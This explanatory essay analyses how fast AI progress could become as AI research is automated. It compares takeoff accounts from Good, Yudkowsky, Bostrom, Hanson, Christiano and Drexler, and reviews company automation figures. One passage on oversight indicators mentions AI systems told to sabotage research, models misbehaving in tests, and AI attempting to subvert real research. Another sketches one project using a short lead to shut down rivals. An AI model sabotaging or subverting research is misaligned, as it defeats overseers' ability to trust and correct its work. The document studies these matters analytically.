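# How fast AI progress would become if AI research is automated piece by piece, across many systems and firms

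## AI research as a set of services, and what takeoff means

Automated AI research means using AI systems to build better AI systems. Researchers have always used software, but language models now write code, prepare data and run experiments that people handled themselves a few years ago, and a better model is also more useful for building the next one. It is an open question how fast AI would improve if this continued one task at a time, in many firms at once.

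The idea of such a feedback loop goes back to the 1960s, when the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than people at designing machines "could design even better machines". He called the result an intelligence explosion. Later writers, including the philosopher Nick Bostrom in 2014, mostly pictured a single system that rewrites itself. K. Eric Drexler, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, rejected this picture in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He described advanced AI as a widening set of services, each a task that a system performs for a person or another program. He called the set comprehensive AI services, and it includes the service of developing new services.

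### The tasks of AI research

AI research breaks down into tasks that differ in what holds them up.

| Task | What the work consists of | What mainly sets its pace |
|---|---|---|
| Ideas | Choosing what to try: a new architecture, a training method, a question worth an experiment | Human judgement |
| Code | Writing and debugging the software for training and testing | Programmers' time |
| Data | Collecting, generating, filtering and labelling training material | Access to sources, checking |
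| Experiments | Trying out ideas at small scale before committing to them | Computing power, programmers' time |
| Training | Running the large computation that produces the model | Computing power |
| Evaluation | Finding out what the model can do and where it fails | Design of tests, human review |
| Deployment | Putting the model to use, monitoring it, collecting feedback | Safety checks, users' habits |

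AI research could also be divided differently. Drexler mentions the development of training algorithms and benchmarks (standard tests for models), architecture search, and chip design, along with tasks for building applications, from interpreting a client's request to upgrading the finished product. He argues that all these tasks are loosely coupled and that none requires competence at everything. Developers can therefore use a system that is good at one task before any system is good at the rest.

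Some of this automation had happened by 2017. Drexler's examples from that year include programs that searched for better network designs, programs that discovered new training algorithms, and automatic tuning of hyperparameters, the settings that a researcher fixes before training starts. In a 2018 London talk, also titled *Reframing Superintelligence*, he said that a senior person at DeepMind had assured him tuning needed human judgement, and that DeepMind then published a paper in which a program did it better than people. He said that automated network design had passed the human level and was "not revolutionizing the world". When a system beats people at one research task, the other tasks still take as long as before.

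Evidence about the tasks is uneven too. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026), which proposes metrics, divides the relevant abilities into software engineering, machine-learning experiments, replication of published research, and the generation and selection of ideas. It notes that existing evaluations mostly cover tasks related to software engineering. Test results are therefore much more informative about the second row of the table than about the first.

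### One improvement on its way round the loop

In this example, which uses invented numbers throughout, a developer's projects each last 40 weeks, and the tasks are done one after another. Ideas take 4 weeks, coding 10, data 6, experiments 10, the main training run 6, evaluation 3 and deployment 1. Of the 10 weeks of experiments, the researchers spend 4 writing experiment code and 6 waiting for the machines.

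Now a better code-writing model arrives and halves all programming time. Coding drops to 5 weeks and the programming part of the experiments drops to 2, so the project takes 33 weeks, 7 fewer than before. Suppose the project produces an even better programming model, which halves programming time again once the researchers start using it. The next project then takes 29.5 weeks, so the second improvement saves only 3.5 weeks. Even if programming took no time, the project would last 26 weeks, which is about 1.5 times as fast as at the start.

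In real projects, tasks overlap, and a developer may spend the saved weeks on more experiments, so that the gain is a better model rather than an earlier one. A good programmer-model may also help with the other rows, such as by finding a way to train with less computation, which would lower the 26-week floor. Most important for what follows, the loop need not stay inside one firm. The developer may have bought the code-writing model from a competitor, run it on a third company's chips and used it to improve a public software library, so that everyone who uses the library shares the benefit.

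### Recursive improvement without a self

Drexler argues that the loop will spread to all of AI research. He assumes that advances in AI will let people automate and speed up every human task, bit by bit. Any part of AI research that nobody has automated yet is a human task, so these advances will let people automate and speed up that part too.

The conclusion follows from the premises, but the argument depends almost entirely on the first one. Someone who doubts that AI will ever match people at choosing research directions has no reason to accept that premise. The argument also covers only tasks that humans do, which excludes training runs. A six-week run would still take six weeks if programs replaced every researcher, unless the programs found a way to shorten it.

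In Drexler's account, AI improvement takes place in the technology base, meaning the common stock of algorithms, architectures, training methods and tools. Systems that build AI systems or explore new ideas are themselves products of earlier research, and they add to the stock from which people and programs build the next ones. No system has to modify itself. Drexler gives the example of self-driving cars, where a central development process gathers the experience of many cars, trains a better version, tests it and sends it out, while the software in each car stays fixed between upgrades. He concludes that "self"-improvement does not happen in any single place. In his view, putting the whole process inside one agent would only make the job harder, since drawing a boundary around a complicated system does not simplify what is inside. *How (and why) to read Drexler on AI*, a guide to his recent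 writing, includes the related lesson that recursive improvement of AI looks much more inevitable than recursive self-improvement.

Language models have challenged parts of this account. Drexler wrote the 2019 text between late 2016 and late 2018 and expected specialised systems for specialised services. Instead, single models came to translate, summarise, program and answer medical questions. After the release of GPT-4 in 2023, he granted that such models were far from anything he had anticipated. They also weakened, significantly though not decisively, his case that a general agent must be more complicated than a set of services. He still thought the abstract picture fitted well. Developers adapt general models to particular roles, and they had begun to use language models to produce training data and feedback for other language models, which is AI-assisted AI development with no model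 rewriting itself. That defence seems fair with regard to pace. The speed of the loop depends more on which research tasks AI systems take over, and how quickly, than on whether seven programs or seven copies of one program do the seven tasks.

### What "asymptotically recursive" means

Drexler calls the process "asymptotically recursive". In mathematics, a curve gets ever closer to an asymptote but need not reach it. The natural reading is that the human share of research shrinks towards zero, with no particular day on which research becomes fully automated. Drexler's wording supports this reading, since he says automation raises the yield of AI progress per unit of human effort "without obvious bound". But he never defined "asymptotically recursive" precisely. When an audience member asked about it in 2018, he answered, "I think I'm abusing the term asymptotic", and said he meant an ongoing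 process of widening scope and rising capability.

As AI research is automated, human work can keep getting more productive even after its share of the research looks negligible. For example, a given advance might take 100 hours of human work at first, then 10, then 1 (the numbers are invented). Each step, including the last, makes an hour of human work ten times as productive. Progress per year may also multiply if a shortage of human hours was limiting the research, but it will hardly change if researchers were waiting for computers.

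### What Drexler claimed about pace

Drexler's claims about speed were strong but vague. He expected feedback loops to tighten as people automate more tasks, allowing AI development at a pace that "has no obvious limits". In the 2018 talk he spoke of a technology base advancing "at AI speed". He described AI tools first putting human insights into practice faster and with less labour, and the process later needing fewer human insights. He expected that people would still be needed for some time to make fundamental innovations and to choose what an automated search should search through.

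Drexler argued that human supervision need not slow this down. Research has to wait for a person who performs one of its tasks, but it can continue while people set objectives, judge results or watch for danger. This applies to basic research on algorithms and training methods, whose products do not act on the world directly. Drexler treated applications separately because they often require repeated consultation with the people they serve. The distinction between participating and supervising is useful, but it depends on supervisors never having to stop the work until they understand a result. If a safety check must finish before the next training run begins, it delays research just as a participant's task does.

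Drexler's phrase "no obvious limits" means that he saw no ceiling. It is not a forecast, because his model contains no rate from which one could calculate a date. He wrote that the model needs no assumptions about how fast particular research tasks become automated, or in what order. The lack of such assumptions makes his account hard to refute, but also of little help to anyone who wants to know whether a year of progress will shrink to six months or to a week. An estimate of that speedup has to come from the rest of the assessment.

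### Three questions in one word

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it. People who argue about takeoff are often arguing about different properties of that period.

One is takeoff speed, the calendar time between two levels of capability. "A two-year takeoff" means little unless both levels are stated.

Smoothness is separate from speed. Progress is smooth if each stretch continues the trend before it, and not smooth if a large part of the gain comes in a jump. Smooth progress can be very fast. A quantity that doubles every month never jumps, but it grows about 4,000-fold in a year. Two countries might also take the same ten years to get from one level to another, one by equal yearly steps and the other by a leap after nine flat years.

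Concentration describes whether one developer pulls far ahead in capability or many stay close together. A takeoff could be fast and still leave a dozen firms side by side if they all buy the same research tools, or it could be slow and end with a single firm in front if only that firm can pay for the computers.

The rival accounts of takeoff differ largely in how they combine these properties. Drexler's is firmest on smoothness. He held that AI research could be thoroughly automated without a technological discontinuity, though this does not rule one out, and that large surprises would come before enormous ones. On concentration, he expected research capacity to be spread widely, beyond any single "box", but also called his model compatible with strong centralisation. Both can be true, because one firm could own most of the world's research systems even if no single system held most of the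 capability. Drexler thought that steep acceleration driven by private tools could open wide gaps of this kind between firms, but he left open whether it would.

### Four terms for measuring progress

Algorithmic efficiency is the inverse of the training compute (the amount of computation) needed to reach a given level of capability. If training a model to that level took 100 units of computation last year and takes 25 this year (invented figures), algorithmic efficiency has grown fourfold.

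An elasticity is the percentage change in an output caused by a one per cent change in an input. Suppose a laboratory's output has an elasticity of 0.4 with respect to the number of its researchers (again an invented figure). Adding one per cent more researchers then raises output by 0.4 per cent. If the elasticity stays constant, doubling the number of researchers raises output by about 32 per cent.

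The research organisation Epoch AI combines each model's results on many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The score rises when developers find better methods and also when they spend more on computation, so a higher score does not by itself show that research has become more efficient.

A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, measured by the time a skilled person would need rather than by how long the model can run. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* recommends reporting it at several success rates, such as 50 and 80 per cent, alongside people's results on the same tasks. These tests show what work AI systems could take over, but a laboratory may not have handed that work to them.

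### The order of the assessment

To get from "AI does part of the research" to a statement about takeoff takes a chain of estimates, and the commonest mistake is to skip links. A reader hears that AI writes most of a firm's code and concludes that the firm now moves several times as fast. In the 40-week example, complete automation of programming gave a factor of 1.5. The steps follow in this order:

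1. Set out what the rival accounts of takeoff predict, so that evidence can count for one and against another.
2. Measure the automation share, the fraction of AI research work that AI systems do, and say on what measure.
3. Turn that share into a speed-up, meaning how many times faster research advances than it would without AI help. Human bottlenecks, the tasks that still run at human speed and limit the whole, enter here.
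4. Compare the calculated speed-up with measured output.
5. Subtract coordination overhead: the time and quality lost in dividing work among many systems and putting the results together again.
6. Allow for the limits that data and experimental compute impose, the latter being the computing power for running research experiments.
7. Test whether faster research keeps accelerating with no growth in outside inputs, first for software alone and then with chip production and the wider economy included.
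8. Estimate how long one turn of the loop takes, and check whether growth stays smooth.
9. Find out who has the research systems, since a developer can keep them for itself or sell them to everyone, and judge whether any lead could grow into dominance over all rivals.
10. Set the result beside published forecasts and explain the differences.

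## What the rival accounts of takeoff predict

Most writers on takeoff agree that AI can help improve AI, but they disagree about how much one improvement helps with the next and whether one developer or many would collect the gains. They therefore make different predictions, some of which people could check well before AI is far beyond human level.

### From a better machine to an explosion

Good (1966) began with an "ultraintelligent machine", which can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, including designing machines. He thought that such a machine would "unquestionably" lead to an intelligence explosion, and that people would never need to invent anything else, provided the machine was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

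Good's "unquestionably" was too strong. Suppose a machine builds a successor 10 per cent better than itself, the successor builds one that is 5 per cent better again, and the gain keeps halving (the numbers are invented). Every machine improves on its designer, but none is more than about 21 per cent better than the original. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) similarly points out that Good's explosion may not happen if ideas become harder to find or if a shortage of some other input holds up the loop.

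Good would be wrong if machines became better than the best people at designing AI but AI progress did not speed up. He also thought an ultraintelligent machine would more likely than not arrive in the twentieth century, a forecast Vernor Vinge quoted in *Technological Singularity*. That forecast failed, but Good's argument about what happens after such a machine arrives does not depend on the date.

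Later authors use his phrase for different things. Cunningham and colleagues define an intelligence explosion as AI capabilities going to infinity in finite time. The philosopher Toby Ord, in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), uses it more loosely to mean rapidly escalating capabilities, including growth that is faster than exponential but never reaches infinity. He doubts that anyone in the field expects a real system to reach infinity, since the equations would stop fitting before then. It is clearer to call the infinite case singular growth and to keep "intelligence explosion" for an acceleration that compresses years of AI progress into months or less. Ten years of progress in a month, followed by a plateau, would then count as an explosion without being singular.

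### How much one improvement helps with the next

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, tried to make Good's claim quantitative in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013). He asked what return AI systems get when they reinvest their intellectual work in improving AI. He compared this return to *k*, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to in a nuclear reactor. The reaction dies out if *k* is below 1 and grows if it is above 1.

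With *k* below 1, progress fizzles, in Yudkowsky's term. His example is a system whose improvement grows only with the logarithm of the work put into it. A million units of work might yield a gain of 6 units (using base-10 logarithms), and adding those 6 units to the original million yields practically nothing more. With *k* slightly above 1, AI gradually raises economic growth as it takes over more of the world's intellectual work. With *k* far above 1, the first system to get sustained returns improves very quickly, by rewriting its software or acquiring more computers, before anyone has time to build a new chip factory.

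Yudkowsky thought the last case was the most likely. Evolution did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as it did to get from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, which suggests that intelligence did not become drastically harder to improve. People have also never used their discoveries to enlarge their brains or speed up their neurons, whereas an AI system could do the equivalent. The evolutionary evidence is weak, as Yudkowsky partly acknowledged by calling his summary "incredibly oversimplified". Some steps that were easy for evolution could well be hard for engineers.

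The reactor comparison also shows why *k* alone does not determine speed. In the first man-made chain reaction, in Chicago in 1942, *k* was 1.0006 and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes. Growth was this slow because the reaction depended on a small fraction of neutrons that appear with a delay. With the same *k* but no delayed neutrons, the number would have doubled every tenth of a second. An AI research loop with modest returns could likewise be fast if each turn took little time.

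Yudkowsky thought the process could start before anyone built Good's ultraintelligent machine. His median guess for the starting point was somewhere between an improved optimising compiler (a program that makes other programs run faster) and a system like a very fast John von Neumann working on many problems at once. If systems in that range did much of the world's AI research for years without a sharp acceleration, that would count heavily against his view. He granted that researchers had already combined intelligence and brute-force search in many new ways without setting off an explosion. He therefore gave any single new combination much less than a 50 per cent chance of setting one off, but thought it much more likely that some combination eventually would.

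In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom put the same issue into a formula:

rate of improvement in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Bostrom models the rate at which a system's intelligence rises as optimisation power (the effort that goes into improving the system, weighted by its quality) divided by recalcitrance (how strongly the system resists improvement). With an optimisation power of 100 and a recalcitrance of 50 (invented numbers), intelligence rises by 2 units a year. If AI help then doubles optimisation power, the rate rises to 4 units a year, but it stays at 2 if recalcitrance has also doubled. Bostrom argued that optimisation power would rise steeply once the system did most of the work of improving itself, and he leaned towards a rapid takeoff.

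Bostrom's critics have concentrated on recalcitrance. Costs in an industry can fall because it is putting in more effort, even if improvement is not getting easier. *Modeling intelligence as a project-specific factor of production* illustrates this with Moore's law, the long decline in the cost of computing. In a variety of industries with exponentially falling costs, production doubles faster than costs halve, so the declines may come from growing experience. Recalcitrance is also hard to measure separately from effort, so anyone can explain a slow year by saying that recalcitrance rose. Until someone estimates the two independently, Bostrom's formula is consistent with almost any rate of progress. The clearest evidence against a rapid takeoff would be AI doing ever more of the research while the rate of progress stayed flat.

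### One leader or many

Who benefits from high returns also depends on whether the gains spread. Yudkowsky asked why, if knowledge produces more knowledge, the country with the most knowledge does not pull further and further ahead of the others. He answered that knowledge crosses borders. In 2013 China was growing faster than Australia because it could easily import what others had already worked out. Early humans did pull further and further ahead of chimpanzees, because their genetic improvements did not pass into the chimpanzee population.

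Yudkowsky sketched two extremes for AI. In the local extreme, a few secretive projects use designs so different that they cannot exchange improvements, and one of them finds an advance that the others lack. With a seven-day lead over its nearest rival, that project might gain enough to shut the rival down. In the global extreme, many projects have similar systems and trade improvements, because selling a discovery to everyone is worth more than keeping it. The AI systems then get high returns as a group, although none could take off alone. He leaned towards the local extreme, mainly because he expected very high returns.

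Some of the conditions for a local takeoff have since become less plausible, and others more plausible. The leading developers have converged on large language models of broadly similar design, which makes it easier for them to use one another's discoveries. But they also publish much less of their best work than they used to.

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, had debated Yudkowsky on these questions since 2008. His argument depends on what he calls lumpiness, which Bergal (2019), who interviewed him, describes as how much progress comes from a few big improvements rather than steadily from many small ones. A team that finds a big improvement may get far ahead of the rest. In *How Deviant Recent AI Progress Lumpiness*, Hanson argued that research on innovation usually finds that most of the value comes from many small advances, and that computer science and AI had followed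 the same pattern so far. He therefore expected change to be rapid once AI could replace nearly all workers, but to happen worldwide at once.

Yudkowsky's counterexample was AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that learned Go without imitating human games or using centuries of human knowledge, and played better than its predecessors. Hanson replied that one big earthquake should not change anyone's estimate of how earthquakes in general are distributed. He said that two big advances in a row would be stronger evidence against him, as would an unusually uneven distribution of citations in machine learning.

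The citation test is weaker than it looks. Citations follow nearly the same distribution in most fields once they are divided by each field's average, but that could be because citations depend on how an advance ranks within its field rather than on how big it is. If so, citations would look the same in a lumpy field as in any other. Hanson acknowledged this possibility in a later note, though he thought it unlikely.

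A more serious objection, made in a comment under the post, is that capability can jump even when innovation arrives in small pieces, if the pieces are useless until the last one is in place. Many small advances went into the first nuclear bomb. None of them alone produced any explosive yield, but together they took the yield from zero to 22 kilotons.

### Why a "slow" takeoff is still fast

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued in 2018 that a very powerful technology rarely arrives before weaker versions have had a large impact. He considered nuclear weapons the biggest exception in history. A worse version of something is usually easier to build, he reasoned, and a worse version of a very powerful AI system would still have a large impact. He therefore expected less capable systems to transform the world before the most powerful ones exist. He applied the same reasoning to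 self-improvement, arguing that before a system improves AI quickly, a weaker one will improve it more slowly.

Christiano thought the best counterargument was the difference between chimpanzees and humans. If the less capable AI systems were like chimpanzees, they would be of little use, and the next step could have enormous effects. He thought the analogy was weak because evolution never selected chimpanzees for their ability to do science, whereas developers select AI systems for usefulness at every stage.

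Christiano called the resulting takeoff slow and gave a test for it, which AI Impacts, a group that studies such forecasts, has reproduced. Takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19 per cent a year. At roughly the recent rate of 3 per cent, it takes about 23 years. Bostrom reserved "slow" for takeoffs that last decades or centuries, and called those that last months or years moderate. Much of what Christiano calls slow is therefore moderate in Bostrom's terms, so two people who expect the same future can disagree about whether to call it slow.

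*A slow takeoff might still look fast* illustrates this with a simple calculation. AI can substitute perfectly for human workers in this example, so total output is the sum of what people produce and what AI produces, and AI output triples every year. If human output stays at 100, the years around the first one-year doubling look like this:

| Year | AI output | Total output | Growth over the previous year |
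|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2 | 101.2 | – |
| 1 | 3.7 | 103.7 | 2% |
| 2 | 11.1 | 111.1 | 7% |
| 3 | 33.3 | 133.3 | 20% |
| 4 | 100 | 200 | 50% |
| 5 | 300 | 400 | 100% |

Output almost doubles between years 0 and 4, and a little growth in human output would complete the doubling, so the takeoff counts as slow. But the economy is growing at an ordinary rate in year 1, and it almost quadruples between years 1 and 5.

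If AI output quadrupled every year instead, the first one-year doubling of total output would begin when AI output reached half of human output. Over the four years before that, total output would have grown by only about 50 per cent. The takeoff would therefore count as fast under Christiano's test, which depends on the rate of growth, even though AI output would follow just as smooth a curve.

In a model by the researcher Tom Davidson, progress is also smooth but rapid. According to *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, he estimated that AI would take about three years to go from being able to do 20 per cent of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them.

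A one-year doubling of world output with no four-year doubling before it would refute Christiano's prediction, but that evidence would come too late to be useful. World output is also a poor measure of what happens inside AI laboratories, where research could speed up for some time before the rest of the economy changed. Yudkowsky rejected the idea that economic growth must pass through intermediate rates. He expected it to stay near its usual level until a takeoff too quick to appear in annual statistics. Several years of strong economic growth from AI, before any system was powerful enough to take over, would therefore favor Christiano's account over Yudkowsky's.

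### Whether the services stay separate

In Drexler's account, many services improve AI technology together. Hanson's 2019 post about Drexler's report, *How Lumpy AI Services?*, distinguished big innovations from big tasks. Hanson considers a task lumpy if one system can do a wide range of work much more efficiently than several specialised systems could. Lumpy tasks would put more of the research into one system even if every innovation were small.

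Hanson drew on economists' work on when firms make things themselves and when they buy them. Firms tend to make things that need close coordination with their main decisions, or that are hard to specify in a contract. Otherwise smaller firms tend to be more efficient, which is why most scholars no longer expect unregulated firms to become huge. He saw no reason to assume AI would be different. The comparison leaves out the cost of training the largest models, which small firms cannot easily split. But a few model makers could supply research services to thousands of firms.

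The critics Hanson quotes expected single agents to overtake separate services. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, agreed that services would come first because structured systems are available sooner and need less computing power. He expected a single agent to outperform them at most tasks once someone could build it, since in deep learning one system trained on a whole task had repeatedly worked better than one assembled from parts. Richard Ngo, also an AI safety researcher, added that many complex tasks do not divide easily and that merging services that need similar abilities would be more efficient. He thought agents would eventually overtake services partly because they would work harder at improving themselves.

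Peter McCluskey, another reviewer of Drexler's report, considered how much human checks would slow the work. If people divided the search for a cancer cure into smaller goals and checked each one, they might delay the cure by hours or by months compared with using a single agent. He could not think of a realistic case in which the delay would give people a strong reason to prefer the agent, though he found the cancer example close enough to be unsettling.

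If Shah and Ngo are right, a takeoff that starts gradually could speed up late, when a single agent overtakes the services. How suddenly this happens depends on how much better the first such agent is than the best combination of services. It might be only slightly better, in which case the change would hardly be visible. Neither critic's argument shows how large the gap would be. By Shah's own reasoning, the agent's developers and their competitors would already have advanced services to help them.

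Drexler had anticipated part of this objection. He argued that training a system on a whole task fits the services account, because such training is powerful but limited in scope, and that broad abilities are best built from well-focused ones. Hanson replied that people have often overestimated how easy it is to run huge firms or to make large software systems without internal structure, and that even the best machine-learning systems of 2019 had a lot of structure. The success of general language models has since favoured Shah on the first of these points, but it has not shown that one agent can improve AI faster than a whole industry can. A system that pulled far ahead while making little use of outside tools and discoveries would be strong evidence against Drexler.

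The services account also allows for rapid change. Yudkowsky cites an early prediction by Hanson that AI would make the world economy double every month to every year, without any single system in the lead. In the global extreme that Yudkowsky describes, people would tend to be left out of the gains because new algorithms do not transfer to human brains.

Smooth progress can also leave one developer far ahead. Suppose a leader stays three months ahead of its rival (the numbers are again invented). If capability doubles every year on some scale, the leader's systems are about 1.2 times as capable as the rival's, but if it doubles every month, they are 8 times as capable. Ord gives this widening gap as one reason faster progress could make a winner-take-all outcome more likely.

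| Account | Jumps | Number of leaders | Role of humans | What should be visible first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | A break once an ultraintelligent machine exists | Not discussed | Build the first such machine and keep it under control | A machine that designs machines better than any person |
| Yudkowsky | Likely, once returns are high enough | Probably one | Build the system that starts the process | Perhaps very little outside the leading project |
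| Bostrom | Possible but not necessary | Probably one if takeoff is fast | Do most of the improvement work until AI does more | AI effort growing faster than the difficulty of progress |
| Hanson | Few, and mostly small | Many, all over the world | Work and innovate until AI can replace nearly everyone | Small advances in many firms |
| Christiano | Unlikely, because weaker systems come first | Not settled by his test | Work alongside increasingly useful AI | Large economic effects, then a four-year doubling of world output |
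| Drexler | Possible but not necessary | Many systems, though one firm might own most of them | Set goals and supervise while doing less of the research | One research task after another automated, with progress speeding up |

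## Measuring how much AI research is automated

In every account of takeoff, AI systems take on more of the work of improving AI, so an estimate of its speed has to start with how much of that work they do now. That share depends on what is counted, and the same project can correctly be described as 80 per cent automated by one measure and 25 per cent by another.

### What to count

Suppose a project would take researchers 400 hours without AI help (the numbers here are invented). Writing its 10,000 lines of code would take 125 of those hours, and choosing a question, designing experiments, interpreting results and discussing them would take the rest. AI agents then write 8,000 of the lines, which is 80 per cent of the code. People would have needed 100 hours to write those lines, so the agents have done 25 per cent of the work as measured in human hours.

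| What is counted | Whole project | AI's part | Automation share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 10,000 | 8,000 | 80% |
| Tasks | 20 | 9 | 45% |
| Hours people would have needed | 400 | 100 | 25% |
| Important decisions | 10 | 1 | 10% |
| Spending | $100,000 | $2,000 | 2% |

Lines of code are easy to count but measure only one kind of work. Counting tasks covers more of the project, but it gives a ten-minute fix the same weight as a month-long investigation. Decisions matter because one bad choice can waste all the other work, but people will disagree about which choices are important. Spending understates AI's share because AI work is cheap. The agents did for $2,000 what people would have charged $10,000 to do at $100 an hour.

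The most useful measure for estimating speed is the number of hours people would have needed to do the work. If agents finish their part of a project in two hours and people spend 300 hours on the rest, counting the hours actually worked would credit the agents with less than 1 per cent of the project, however long their part would have taken people. But nobody can observe how long people would have taken, so someone has to guess.

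Measures of automation also differ in whether they track what AI could do, as benchmarks do, or what it actually does. Cunningham and colleagues call research automatable when AI can make improvements at least as good as those of human researchers, on its own and at the same cost. A firm might still employ people to do that research because it is slow to adopt new tools or because regulation requires it to.

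### Indicators a developer could report

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* proposes fourteen indicators for developers, governments and outside researchers to track. Ten of them relate to how much of the research AI does.

| Indicator | What it would reveal | What could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| AI results on research tests | Which tasks AI might take over | Real research has vaguer goals and lasts longer |
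| Trials of AI alone, people alone and both together | Whether people still improve the result | The outcome depends on the people's skill and the choice of tasks |
| Yearly fall in the compute needed for a given score | Whether research is yielding more | Better data or larger training runs may be the cause |
| Staff surveys | Where researchers find AI useful | Answers are subjective |
| AI's part in high-stakes decisions | Whether AI shapes training runs, compute budgets and releases | Staff may play down AI's part, and the decisions may be poor |
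| Researchers' use of time | Whether people now direct and review AI rather than do the work | Company priorities also shift people's time |
| Number of researchers and spread of their performance | Whether fewer people can do the research | Funding and the job market also affect hiring |
| Division of compute among uses | Whether the firm's own AI agents take a growing part | More efficient software needs less compute for the same work |
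| Compute as a share of research spending | Whether the firm is replacing labour with machines | Larger training runs raise the share too |
| Lists of what AI may do without approval | How much a firm lets AI do alone | Practice may differ from the written rules |

The time indicator is the closest to the hours measure in the example. Tracking software, perhaps with an AI system that classifies what is on the screen, would sort a researcher's day into activities such as debugging, designing experiments, prompting an AI assistant and reviewing its output. If researchers moved much of their time from debugging and designing experiments to prompting and reviewing, that would be strong evidence of automation. The software still has to be written, and employees may object to it.

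Firms already have figures on spending, but these are harder to interpret. Suppose a firm spends $60 million on compute for research and $40 million on everything else, so compute is 60 per cent of its spending (again, invented numbers). If it then adds $80 million for a larger training run, the share rises to 78 per cent, although AI does no more of the research than before. Headcount can mislead in the opposite direction, because firms may hire more researchers as automation advances and the tasks that still need people become more valuable.

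The remaining four indicators concern oversight. They cover how often a firm's checks catch an AI system that testers have told to sabotage research, how models misbehave in tests, how often AI-produced work turns out to have defects, and how often AI systems have tried to subvert real research. Defects also affect the automation share, since work that people have to redo should not count as automated.

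Even a full set of indicators could miss the most important change. If people still did one essential task, such as setting research directions, the indicators might show almost complete automation while that task limited the pace of research. Automating it would then barely change the indicators, even if research sped up a great deal. Most of the indicators also detect automation only after it has happened, and firms would collect most of the data themselves.

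### Anthropic's figures

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has published some of the most detailed data. Its *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged into its codebase in May 2026. The figure was in the low single digits before Anthropic released its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025.

The 80 per cent refers to lines merged for production that Anthropic can attribute to Claude. The company's leaders have also said that Claude writes 90 per cent or more of its code, which is the figure The Decoder used in its headline, but that includes scripts and experimental code. Anthropic considers 80 per cent conservative because its tracking misses some of Claude's lines, and because other software generated some of the lines not credited to Claude. But a count limited to production code is poorly suited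 to measuring research, where much of the code is written only to run an experiment.

In September 2026 Anthropic published a prototype of a broader measure, the R&D Automation Index. It uses a scale from Epoch AI. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes the scale, which runs from AL0, where AI has no part in the work, to AL5, where it works without a person in the loop. At AL3, AI can do large portions of a task under close human direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", AI can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises.

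Anthropic rated 26 per cent of its AI research and development at AL4 in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. It rated more than 90 per cent at AL3 or AL4, a figure that includes the 26 per cent, and none at AL5. The overlap is easy to miss in press accounts. The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* and Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* both mention the 90 per cent separately, as work on which Claude "also" collaborates. Mint describes Claude as leading about a quarter of the work and collaborating under close direction on roughly two-thirds.

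"Leads" is a strong word for AL4, since a person still provides the prompt and may have chosen the problem. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) goes further, describing the 26 per cent as work "autonomously completed" with only high-level supervision, although AL4 requires AI to complete only most of a task. Staff of both Anthropic and OpenAI helped write the paper, so even people close to the data can omit a qualification when they summarise it.

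The rise from 1 to 26 per cent also depends on where the line between levels is drawn. If much of the work was just short of AL4 in February, a modest improvement in Claude could have raised a quarter of the work to that level. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work from internal records, including Slack messages. The index is still more useful than a count of code because it covers research as well as programming, but it would be more convincing if outside researchers rated a sample of the same records.

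### Google and OpenAI

Alphabet, Google's parent company, reported on its earnings call for the last quarter of 2025 that AI generated 50 per cent of new code at Google. This does not mean that Google was less automated than Anthropic, because the figure is several months older and covers new code at a company that makes many kinds of software, most of it presumably unrelated to training models. For research, Chan and colleagues quote only a general statement from Google that its staff use AI in almost all coding, technical design and research ideation, "to different degrees depending on the task".

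In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI instead made a claim about capability, announcing that it had built an "automated research intern". By this it means a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct it and set the priorities. A real intern also learns what a team cares about and sometimes questions the assignment, but the definition requires neither.

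In the company's data, people had intervened in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that its agents completed successfully. This figure excludes failed tasks, so the agents must have completed fewer than half of all such tasks without help. If, hypothetically, they succeeded at 60 tasks out of 100, they did fewer than 30 unaided.

*OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* (Jungco, 2026) reports that by mid-August OpenAI's researchers were also running 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. The ratio measures how much the agents ran, and some of their output may have been useless or have duplicated other work, so it doesn't show that each researcher had gained the equivalent of three colleagues.

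OpenAI also reported a hundredfold increase in the share of its research compute used for internal coding inference (running models to write code for its own staff). The starting share must have been at most 1 per cent, since a hundredfold increase from anything higher would exceed 100 per cent. The increase is good evidence that OpenAI finds the agents worth the scarce computing power they use, but it doesn't show how much of the research they do.

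### Tests and surveys

An agent can write all the code for an experiment and still fail to produce good research. Suppose agents do all the engineering for two research projects, but specialists in the subject reject both results. Measuring automation by the share of code that agents wrote would give 100 per cent, while measuring it by the share of results that experts accept would give zero.

In April 2026 Anthropic published a test in which AI agents worked on an open research problem, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score was how much of the gap they closed between the weak supervisor's performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23 per cent of the gap in roughly a week. The agents closed 97 per cent in 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of compute, and designed all the experiments themselves.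 But people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric, and the agents' method did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

The numerical score probably helped the agents, because they could try one variation after another and see at once which worked. They could not have asked a specialist to judge every attempt. Much of AI research has such scores, so agents could automate a lot of it even if they need them. But a developer that tests its agents mainly on scored problems will overestimate how much research they can do.

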